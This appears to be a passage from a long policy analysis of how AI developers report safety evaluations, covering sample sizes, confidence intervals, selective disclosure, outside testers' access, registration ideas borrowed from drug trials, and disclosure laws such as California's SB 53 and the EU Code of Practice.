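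Meeting a criterion's minimum requirements earns half a point, and meeting its further requirements as well earns a full point. Graders score each test in a report separately, except on five criteria about the developer's overall conclusions. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human graders and those for AI graders, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test, and 19 or 20 apply to a multiple-choice test. The tests in the o3, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reports therefore had different maximum scores. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion that applies.

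Governments have written broader guidance. *Best Practice*, from July 2026, by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers on running automated tests. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the UK, the US and the EU. The guidance doesn't cover refusal tests, agent tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, so most published violation rates fall outside its scope, though much of its statistical advice would suit them too.

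In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation department (ISED) asks testers to disclose at least the purpose of the test, the method, the exact model and settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the result, and any conflicts of interest. The request applies to tests of every kind.

In the US, CAISI released a draft guide to automated tests, AI 800-2, in January 2026. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, one of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results, and NIST took comments until 31 March. The international network still linked to the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

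A second NIST draft, AI 200-2, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), followed in August. It presents a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). An organisation picks tests and tools according to what it wants to learn about its own AI system. This might help a hospital or a bank design a suitable test, but if each designs its own, readers will have trouble comparing the scores. The method mainly covers what to test rather than what to publish afterwards.

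Two proposed summary cards have confusingly similar names. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers about reporting problems and proposes a short card that lists a model's scores, the languages tested and any outside risk assessment. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that automatically collects published results and shows what is missing from them. It draws on 730 recommendations from 52 papers and on interviews with 12 people who run tests or rely on them. The site covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Staufer and colleagues proposed a third format, Audit Cards. According to McCaslin and colleagues, an Audit Card records the circumstances of a test, such as the tester's computing resources and access to data, and whether anyone independently reviewed the work.

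Anthropic published its own advice on 13 November 2026, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. Much of it concerns test design, but Ryan writes that Anthropic also recommends stating the statistical uncertainty and documenting the configuration so that others can reproduce the result. Anthropic warns that a score can change with details as small as the order of the answer options, so a reader who doesn't know the configuration can't tell whether two scores are comparable.

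### Items, runs and intervals

To meet STREAM's minimum on test size, a report must give "the number of unique questions or other items that models were evaluated against". Because the items must be unique, a tester who runs 25 scenarios ten times each has to report 25 items, not 250.

If the developer used only part of a longer test, it must also report the size of the original and "how the item subset was chosen" to get full credit. Suppose a model fails 20 items in a test of 200. A random half would contain about ten of the failures, but a developer who picked the half after seeing the results could leave out all 20.

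The minimum for reporting uncertainty is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and "Confidence intervals must include the confidence level". Full credit also requires the number of runs, and the figures must appear in the text, a table or a clearly labelled graph. If developers followed this standard, most of the error bars that Arawjo found unlabelled would be labelled.

The criterion still has two weaknesses. It lets the developer choose the method, so an interval of 0% to 0% for category E in the invented table would probably pass. It also doesn't require the developer to say whether the interval describes performance on these items or on new items like them. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an imaginary model that averages 47.3% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points and a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. Two standard errors are 2 × 8.2/√10,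 or 5.2 points, which matches the interval's margin, so the interval seems to cover only the variation between runs of the same questions.

The International Network also asks for a measure of uncertainty. It recommends several runs per item and, where possible, a power calculation to choose the number of items. Testers often adjust their prompts to bring out a model's best performance, and if they do this on the same items that produce the final score, the score will be too high. The network therefore suggests, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and keeping 20–30% for the final test, though this is harder to do on a small test.

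With 50 items, that would leave only 10 to 15 for the published score, and the upper bound after a clean result would rise from 5.8% to between 18% and 26%. The network acknowledges that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the absolute number of items matters more. A test of ordinary refusals may need no adjustment, in which case the tester can use every item for the score. Dangerous-capability tests are more of a problem because they need the most adjustment and tend to have the fewest items.

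ISED proposes confidence intervals for "almost all evaluations" and gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval from 74% to 89%, which matches the Wilson method. A second model scores 87, and ISED warns that the difference may mean nothing. Even a paired comparison would not help much here. The evidence would be strongest if the second model answered the same 83 questions correctly plus four more. But if the models were equally good, four questions on which they differed would still all favor the same model one time in eight.

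For comparisons like this, the most useful suggestion is the NIST draft's advice to consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes. Readers could then pair two models' answers or group related items, and would not need to rely on the publisher's intervals. Testers who want to keep their prompts secret could publish the results under anonymous item numbers.

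The Princeton researchers wanted the draft to go further and make repeated runs a basic requirement. They had tested 14 leading models, running each task five times, and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. They defined reliability as how consistently a model behaves, how well it copes with small changes to a task and how well it predicts its own failures. A buyer who sees only a higher average could wrongly assume the new model is also more predictable.

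### Versions, settings and gaps

STREAM requires developers to state which version of the model they tested, whether it was identical to the released one and which safeguards were active. To receive full credit, developers that tested only an earlier version must estimate how its abilities differ from those of the released model. The International Network also wants testers to record which company ran the model. Several companies may offer the same open model, and some run a compressed copy or set it up incorrectly, which can lower its scores.

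Published results usually lack far more basic information. Reuel and colleagues examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure, and 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum response length was missing in 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, was missing in 93.9%. For 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark, both the developer and an outside party had reported results. The outside parties supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers supplied none.

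Part of the gap may come from how the site collects its data, because the database could miss a setting that appears only in the text of a long report. Either way, without the settings it is hard for someone comparing scores to find out why they differ. In 52% of 181 groups of results where several organisations had reported the same measure, the scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold.

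That threshold suits some tests badly because it doesn't account for sample size. If a model had an 83% chance of success on every item of a 100-item test, two runs would differ by more than five percentage points about 30% of the time. The threshold can also be far too loose for violation rates, since 0.5% and 5% differ by a factor of ten but by less than five points.

An average can hide a very poor result. When Dhar and colleagues filled in a card for a version of the open model OLMo 2, they found its safety performance reported only as an average of 80.6 across six datasets. If that was a simple average, the model could have scored about 97 on five datasets and zero on the sixth. The cards for Qwen3-4B-Base and Gemini Flash 2.0 have "N.A" throughout the safety section, meaning that Dhar and colleagues found no public information. The label shows that information is missing, but not whether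 nobody ran the test or the developer kept the result private.

The following table compares five of the proposals on the details that matter most for small samples and selective disclosure.

| Proposal | Number of items | Interval | Missing or suppressed cells | Model version | Tests run but not reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | Yes, and the size of the full test | Yes, or a similar measure | Partly: refusals and excluded questions | Yes | Partly: other important evidence |
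| International Network | Advises a power calculation | Yes, or a similar measure | No | Yes, in the tester's records | No, but testers should record discarded settings |
| ISED | Only as part of describing the data | Yes, for almost all tests | No | Yes | No |
| Dhar and colleagues (EvalCards) | No | No | Partly: "N.A" for anything unavailable | Yes | No |
| Reuel and colleagues (Evaluation Cards) | Not compulsory | Not compulsory | Shows missing documentation, not missing results | Not compulsory | No |

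None of the five requires a complete list of the tests a developer ran. STREAM comes closest. If a developer tested all 600 prompts in the invented example and published a score for 580, STREAM would require it to disclose the difference and explain how it chose the 580. But the developer could leave category F out of the report by treating it as a separate test.

Another of STREAM's criteria shows how to close this gap. Developers must either report what happened when they changed an important test condition, such as the level of safeguards, or state that they did not try this. A developer that tried it and disliked the result could meet the criterion only by publishing the result or lying. Developers might meet a similar rule for whole tests with a sentence such as "We ran nine safety tests on this model and report seven", followed by the names of the other two and the reasons for leaving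 them out.

### The invented table, reported well

A good report of the invented test would keep every category, including F, and give an interval for each. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Category | Prompts | Violations | Violation rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| B | 150 | 6 | 4% | 1.8% to 8.5% |
| C | 100 | 5 | 5% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
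| D | 80 | 3 | 3.75% | 1.3% to 10.5% |
| E | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 7.1% |
| F* | 20 | 12 | 60% | 38.7% to 78.1% |
| Total, for this mix of prompts | 600 | 30 | 5% | 3.5% to 7.0% |

*Few prompts, so the rate is imprecise. Even the low end of the interval is a serious concern.

The table also needs some notes. The details here are as invented as the data:

| Subject | Note |
|---|---|
| Model | The version released on 2 March, with no standing instructions |
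| Prompts | The whole test, with no two prompts from the same template |
| Runs | One per prompt, with no missing or unusable responses |
| Grading | An AI grader; people checked all 30 flagged responses and a random 190 of the other 570, and found no errors |
| Intervals | For new prompts of the same kind, assuming correct grading |
| Small categories | Included in the total; not ranked if they have fewer than 30 prompts, a rule set before testing |
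| Other versions | Two earlier ones, tested on different prompts, with violation rates of 9% and 7% |
| Other tests | One agent test, stopped after 12 of 50 tasks because its software failed |

Readers can use these notes to look for problems that the intervals don't cover. For example, reviewers checked only a third of the responses that the grader had passed. If the grader had missed seven violations, a random third of those responses would have included none of them about 6% of the time. The check therefore can't confidently rule out seven missed violations, which would raise the overall rate from 5% to 6.2%.

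The note on other versions lets readers judge how much luck could have affected the choice of model. The developer used different prompts for the earlier versions, so it did not pick the lowest of three scores on the same test. Without the note on the agent test, a reader might assume that nobody had tried to test the model as an agent. All of this fits on about a page. A file with the result for each prompt would also let readers make paired comparisons with later models.

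### Good reports of poor tests

A perfectly documented test can still measure the wrong thing. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 79% of safety benchmarks reduce safety to pass-or-fail rates, which ignore how serious each failure is. If one model tells five offensive jokes in 100 responses and another gives five sets of working bomb instructions in 100, both have a violation rate of 5%. Reporting that rate more precisely would not reveal the difference.

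McCaslin and colleagues accept this limitation. They write that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed", as long as outsiders have enough information to discover the flaws, and they warn against using STREAM scores to judge whether a model is safe. This is a good answer when readers can see the flaw in the details that STREAM requires. For instance, a sample question might be much too easy, or a developer's explanation of how the test relates to a real threat might be unconvincing. STREAM also encourages developers to publish both a model's best score and its average, since one dangerous answer may matter more than many harmless ones.

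Other flaws show up only in the model's responses. The researchers at Princeton University used an AI model to check full transcripts from a customer-service test of AI agents, and found that the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Final accuracy scores would not have shown this. NIST's draft describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, and the Princeton group wants NIST to treat it as a precondition for evaluating the safety of agents. The danger of publishing transcripts of weapons tests doesn't apply to most customer-service tests.

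Better test design would reduce the problem before any score is reported. Anthropic advises test designers to use a scoring guide that separates more severe cases from less severe ones, and to give separate pass-or-fail scores for different aspects of a response. A developer following this advice could publish the number of severe violations next to the total. None of the five proposals in the comparison table specifically requires that count, though readers would often learn more from it than from the overall rate.

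### Keeping dangerous details private

Under STREAM, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if it states that it has shown that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes a statement from that party. The developer can do the same with proof that testers tried hard enough to bring out a model's abilities, if describing their methods would help attackers.

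This is much better than an unexplained gap, but it makes STREAM scores harder to interpret. A report could earn full marks even if only one government institute could see many of its details. Readers would depend on how carefully the institute had checked them. A statement that it had "reviewed the method and found it sound" would be more useful than one that it had received a document. McCaslin and colleagues also let developers use the procedure for details that the standard does not list as sensitive, if the developers reasonably believe that publishing them would harm the public. This is sensible because nobody can list every hazard in advance, but a developer could also use the procedure to withhold embarrassing details.

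ISED suggests giving the public enough information to understand a result, letting trusted bodies such as governments see more, and giving developers full details of the weaknesses in their own models. For a jailbreak test, the public might learn how many attacks the testers tried and how many succeeded, without seeing the attacks themselves.

ISED also recommends that testers keep some test questions private so that developers can't train on them. It leaves open how many, but argues that the risk would fall substantially only if testers withheld a large proportion, because developers could use published questions to generate similar ones for training. STREAM requires developers to disclose only one sample question per test, which they may partly black out, so nearly all of a typical test could stay private.

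### Time and adoption

Reporting standards also take time to follow, and AI companies often prepare their model reports under commercial deadlines. Up to 18 of STREAM's criteria apply to each test and another five apply to the report as a whole, so a report on ten tests could need as many as 185 answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many answers take only a few sentences and that developers can state shared details once. They also provide a three-page template with blanks to fill in, which they hope will save time.

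Some criteria cost far more to meet than others. A tester already knows the number of items, the number of runs and the model version, so cost is a poor excuse for omitting them. An interval takes only a minute to calculate. Comparing a model with human experts is far more expensive. In one of STREAM's imaginary examples, 15 experts are paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, or as much as $24,000 before bonuses. Cost is a reasonable excuse for omitting this comparison, and STREAM lets developers do so if they explain why it isn't feasible and offer another way to interpret the score.

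Reuel and colleagues think new forms will fail for a different reason. Developers already write model reports, and few have adopted earlier forms that required them to enter the same information again. Their site therefore gathers what is already public and shows what is missing, without giving grades or setting a pass mark. This takes developers almost no work, but the site can't include information that nobody published. For the typical benchmark on the site, only 10.7% of the documentation was available, or about three of the 28 fields.

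There is little evidence so far that developers follow any of these proposals. The three company reports that analysts scored against STREAM came out before the standard did, so their results are a baseline for measuring later progress and don't show whether developers have adopted it. Dhar and colleagues filled in all three sample cards themselves and acknowledge that they haven't yet tested whether the cards are useful. The Evaluation Cards site has a field for a pre-registration link, which was empty for every benchmark.

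Governments have adopted each other's work more quickly. The International Network based its guidance partly on NIST's draft, and ISED refers testers to both documents. ISED also points to a reporting template from CAISI and expects such templates to become more common, though it warns that rigid ones could encourage developers to game them. Reuel and colleagues are working to integrate their cards with Hugging Face and other large platforms. People choosing a model to download could then see which details were missing from its test results, and developers would have a commercial reason to supply them.

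## Registration, outside testing and legal duties to disclose

A reader who applies a checklist to a safety report can only assess what the developer included. Suppose that each test of a model has a 30% chance of giving a worrying result, independently of the others. One developer runs six tests and publishes them all. All six would be clean only about 12% of the time, so a clean report is fairly good evidence that the model is safer than assumed. Another developer runs twelve tests and publishes the six best. At least six of the twelve would be clean about 96% of the time, so a clean report from this developer is almost no evidence of safety. Both reports could still get full marks on the checklist for their item counts, intervals and model versions.

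To tell the two apart, readers need a list of the tests the developer ran, and the developer must not be able to edit it after seeing the results. Registration, outside testing and disclosure laws could each supply part of this list.

### What registration revealed about antidepressants

Medicine has the best evidence on what such a list can reveal. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires drug companies to register every trial they intend to use in support of an application to sell a drug, so it knows about trials that no journal published. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants with the published articles. The files covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients.

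| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published in line with that judgment | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journals published 51 of the 74 trials, and 48 of those 51 (94%) appeared to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged only 38 of the 74 (51%) to be positive. If every published article had agreed with the FDA, 37 of the 51 (73%) would have been positive, so missing trials account for about half of the difference. The rest comes from 11 articles that presented their results more favorably than the FDA did. A good checklist might have caught some of those 11, but it could not have found the 22 negative or questionable trials that nobody published.

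Registration does not force anyone to publish. Since 2007, US law has required the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public website, normally within a year of finishing. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* in 2020 that sponsors had posted results on time for only 41% of 4,209 trials whose results were due, and had posted them at all for 64%. The government had not fined any of the sponsors that failed to comply. Still, the register listed the trials, so the researchers could count the missing results, and sponsors could hide less by staying silent than companies can in Dye's model of disclosure.

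### What an AI developer would register

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a developer may produce a new version of a model every week. Registering each test separately would require 2,600 registrations a year if the developer ran 50 tests on each weekly version. It would be more practical to register one standing plan that states which tests the developer will run and when, and to have software log each run.

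METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, illustrates possible timing rules. Its imaginary developer runs lighter tests each time the effective computing power behind a model doubles, after each later phase of training, and before giving more teams access. It does a full risk assessment before release and, for its most capable models, at least every six months, with some exceptions. Outsiders who knew these rules and the dates of the triggering events could work out which results should exist.

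The plan would also have to fix the choices that can change a score:

| What the developer registers | What it could otherwise do after seeing results |
|---|---|
| The rule for choosing which version gets the official test | Publish the luckiest of ten versions |
| Each test, with its number of distinct items and runs | Drop a test, or the worst half of one |
| The grader, and how unusable responses count | Choose the more flattering denominator |
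| Minimum counts and thresholds for concern | Set a floor that removes one bad category |
| When testing stops | Add items until the model passes |
| When results will appear | Withhold a result without saying so |

A developer can register test items while keeping them secret by registering a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file of prompts. Nobody can feasibly recover well-chosen secret prompts from the code. Changing a single word in the file would change the code, so an auditor who later sees the file can check that the items are the original ones.

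The speed of AI testing makes registration less reliable than it is for drug trials. Drug companies can't easily run a large trial in secret and then register it as new. An AI developer could run a test in an afternoon, see that the model passed, register the test the next morning and run it again. The registration date would be accurate, but it would not show that the developer registered the test before knowing the result. Logs from the testing system would help if an outsider could inspect them. A more reliable safeguard is for someone other than the developer to hold the test items until the official test.

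Developers also need to run tests they did not plan. A tester who notices an odd answer should follow it up immediately, and a rule that treated this as a breach would discourage people from looking for faults. Medical researchers label unplanned analyses as exploratory, and the same label would work here. The plan can also change, provided the old version stays visible. *JudgeSense* added its minimum of 100 items late, and a register would show this as a dated amendment.

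AI developers have hardly begun to do any of this, judging by the empty pre-registration fields on the Evaluation Cards website.

### Who controls what outside testers publish

An outside tester can make selective disclosure harder by running the tests and keeping its own copy of the results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that lasting access to the same model lets outsiders repeat a developer's tests, so that the developer can't simply pick its best runs. But this helps the public only if the tester is free to publish. The Future of Life Institute compared the arrangements for eight developers' models from late 2025 or earlier, partly from the companies' own survey answers:

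| Developer and model | Publication of outside findings |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Testers may publish after the company has reviewed and possibly redacted the text |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Testers need approval for work done before release, but not for independent tests of the released model |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google does not name the testers, and its own staff rate the severity of the findings and write the reports |
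| xAI, Grok 4 | Testers, whom xAI does not name, may publish after company review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | Testers may publish without approval once the model is out |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No information |

OpenAI has the final say over which parts of outside reports go into its system cards. It shows testers its summary of their findings before release so that they can correct factual errors. Testers therefore could not insist that OpenAI add a finding it had left out. In practice, OpenAI lets some critical work appear, and METR published its full report on GPT-5.

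OpenAI's testers work under a confidentiality agreement before a model's release, when a bad finding could still change the decision to release it. After release, anyone with an account can test the model and publish the results. Testers who are allowed to publish may still not do so. Z.ai's arrangement is the most liberal in the table, but the tester it named, CAICT, keeps most of its results anonymous.

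Access affects how much a tester can learn. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that limits on the number of queries can leave testers with too little data for a statistically significant result. A tester who can make only 300 independent attempts cannot get the upper bound on a failure rate below about 1%, even if the model never fails. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, from seeing only the model's answers to full access to its internal workings. At the middle level, testers can see the probabilities the model assigns to possible words, which can give a more precise estimate from the same number of questions. Deeper access also makes it easier to steal trade secrets or misuse the model, though Charnock and colleagues think technical and legal safeguards could probably contain these risks.

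A late change can make even a skilled, independent tester's results out of date. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes how the UK institute tested OpenAI's safeguards before the release of GPT-5.5. In six hours, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting past the model's refusals. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The test presumably made the product safer, but it did not give the public an independent result for the version OpenAI released.

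### NIST's tests on blind data

In July 2026 NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which solves some of these problems, although not yet for safety. Outside organisations supply datasets, developers supply models, and NIST runs the tests. Developers never see the data, so they can't train on it or try the test in advance.

Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and rules may submit a model. NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. According to its *AITE Overview*, NIST posts results for all submitted systems and names the organisations behind them. Under the programme's road map (NIST, 2026), the leaderboard will show the dataset, task, scores and "measures of uncertainty" for each "eligible" model.

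If NIST follows the first of these rules strictly, a developer that submits ten versions will have ten public scores, and readers can see that the top score is the best of ten. However, the word "eligible" may leave room for bias if NIST rules out a model after seeing its score, though not if it does so before testing. Neither document gives developers a right to withdraw after submission or expressly forbids withdrawal.

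The rules of an older NIST programme, GenAI, are more specific. Participants must make at least one valid submission for each challenge they register for. Those who leave early must stop using NIST's data, but NIST may still name them and publish their rankings. Participants may discuss their own results but may not use rankings in advertising. A similar rule on withdrawal would strengthen AITE, because a developer that could leave after a bad score could keep that score from being published, just as it could if it had tested privately.

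AITE's first three tasks involve controlling quantum devices (641 trials), checking human genome data (10,000) and recognising public emergencies in images (3,000). A safety test with 10,000 independent prompts and no violations would support a violation rate below 0.03%, a far lower limit than most tests in model reports can support. But 10,000 realistic attempts to misuse a model would be much harder to collect than 10,000 genome images. AITE began with results from a single model, and NIST's *FAQs* warn that scores on so few datasets are weak evidence of performance on new ones.

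The programme is also voluntary. AITE's published rules do not provide for a list of developers that declined, like the one AILuminate has for its French results, so a developer that expects a bad score can stay out unnoticed.

### When a government tester stops publishing

Government testers have no products to sell, but their superiors can stop them from publishing. In June 2026 administration officials told CAISI, the US testing centre, to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. Later that month Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) presented publication as a way to keep America's competitive edge and stressed the centre's role in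 finding weaknesses in Chinese models.

The halt was partial. On 23 July the centre and its UK counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), about a Chinese model. The assessment's chart of success rates on a hacking test has error bars labelled as 95% confidence intervals, which is more than many developers provide. By November the centre, under a new name, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (Associated Press, 2026). The centre's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's.

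One assessment is not enough to establish a pattern. But if a government published mainly its findings on foreign models, readers would learn far more about the faults of those models than about the faults of domestic ones, even if every published number was accurate.

### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which is a risk that could contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

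Some information goes only to the state. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days, and these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. A developer may redact details from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

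New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for others to repeat the procedure. This duty was unusually specific, but it did not require developers to publish the records. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced much of the text with wording modelled on California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

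The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Signatories send the European Commission's AI Office a detailed report on their most capable models, those that may pose "systemic" risks. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Signatories publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

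| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results | Similar to California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary |
| Regulators only | Internal-use risk summaries, incident reports | Incident reports | Full model report, incident reports |
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security | Trade secrets and public safety, among others | Protection of safeguards, commercial sensitivity |
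| Minimum number of items | None | None | None |
| Interval with each published score | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The Code comes closest to a statistical standard. It calls for tests to be valid and reproducible and for developers to leave a safety margin for uncertainty, as METR's template reflects. These requirements give the AI Office grounds to object to a test with four items, but they don't entitle the public to know how few items the test had. The five samples help show what a test involves, but they are too few to check its score. If 10% of a model's responses were violations, five random samples would include none about 59% of the time.

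According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the Code also requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or the developer can't find such evaluators after reasonable efforts. Signatories must give evaluators "appropriate" access, but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, the Code does not specify what that means in practice.

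Most of the scores that developers publish fall outside all three sets of rules. A model that often writes harassing messages or encourages self-harm might do serious harm without posing a catastrophic or systemic risk. Even for the risks that the rules cover, a "summary" can be very short. If category F in the invented table concerned biological weapons, a developer in California could report 12 violations in 20 prompts, or write that results in one category were under review. Omitting F entirely would be legally riskier, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

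Voluntary standards may gain some legal force through SB 53. A large developer's framework must explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices", a phrase METR's template quotes from the law. The company must then follow its framework. If reporting the number of items and an interval became normal practice, a developer that didn't do so would at least have to describe a different approach in public.

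In December 2025 President Trump ordered a new task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the same order, he told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard that would override state rules, according to Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework*. Such a standard could be stronger or weaker than California's. The order itself did not cancel any state law.

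### The unpublished federal framework

Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told US agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access. Developers can provide a model under nondisclosure terms for up to 30 days before they plan to share it with other trusted partners. The order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence.

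The White House presented the finished framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relied on people briefed on the meetings, the framework covers only closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, and defines neither term clearly. A later Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House barred attendees from scanning or photographing the document, and that the framework has no process for companies to report incidents publicly.

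The legal group Protect Democracy sued for the documents on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Readers therefore face several versions of Dye's problem, because they do not know which models qualify, which developers took part, what the tests measured or how any model did. A company's statement that the government reviewed its model could mean that the model passed a demanding test or that officials had access to it for a few days and raised no objection.

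A separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, calls for outside reviews and internal checks. Six companies signed it in September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. It is voluntary and appears to have no legal force, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*. On 3 December the White House announced dates for carrying it out, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists:

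| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

An auditor with access to testing logs could check whether a company's public results match the full list of tests it ran, which readers cannot do. The dates Reuters reports do not include one for publishing the auditors' findings. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but shareholders can read the auditor's opinion. Without similar disclosure, the public will learn that an audit took place but not what the auditors found.

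### Confidential or public

Secrecy has advantages in this field. Publishing the details of how the government measures a model's hacking ability could help a developer train the model to look harmless. Companies may also show more to a tester who promises discretion. The UK institute's work on GPT-5.5 led to a fix before the model's public release, and METR saw internal evidence at Anthropic that the company would not have published. Voluntary arrangements can change quickly when a test becomes too easy, whereas a legislature might take years to update a legally required test. David Sacks, then a White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it.

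A legal minimum sample size could also backfire. If a law required 1,000 items, a developer could write 25 scenarios and produce 40 slight variations of each. If results on variations of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 items would give about as much information as 49 independent ones. A requirement to report the number of distinct scenarios, with an uncertainty interval that accounts for the similarity of items within each scenario, would be harder to game than a minimum number of items.

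These are good arguments for keeping test content secret and methods flexible, but much weaker ones for hiding the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the federal framework "baffling" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, which generally opposes regulation, argues against the secrecy more fully in Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*. He accepts that officials should withhold details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. Secrecy also invites suspicion that a model passed or failed because of its maker's connections in government.

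Confidentiality can also weaken a voluntary scheme by keeping companies from joining. Semafor reported concerns in the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the framework. The government would then mostly test models from companies that already had close ties to it.

The main argument for a legal duty is that voluntary disclosure can stop at any time. CAISI's public assessments ended because officials changed their minds, and a developer can drop a table from its next system card without explanation. A company that voluntarily discloses a bad result may also lose customers to a rival that doesn't disclose its own. A duty that applies to both companies removes that disadvantage.

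A narrow duty to disclose would preserve most of the benefits of confidentiality. On the day it releases a model, a developer would publish the name of every safety test it had run on that version. For each test, it would give the number of distinct items and runs, and either the result with an interval or the reason for withholding it. The prompts, transcripts and working attacks would go only to a regulator or an auditor, who would confirm that the list was complete. If a test's name were sensitive, the developer could describe the test in general terms.

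Versions that a developer never releases, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, are harder to deal with. Requiring developers to publish results immediately might discourage early testing, but exempting unreleased versions permanently would let a developer test ten versions and list only the best. US law lets companies delay posting clinical-trial results for products that regulators have not yet approved. A similar compromise could let an AI developer wait until it released the next model in the same series, then report how many earlier versions it had tested and how they did.
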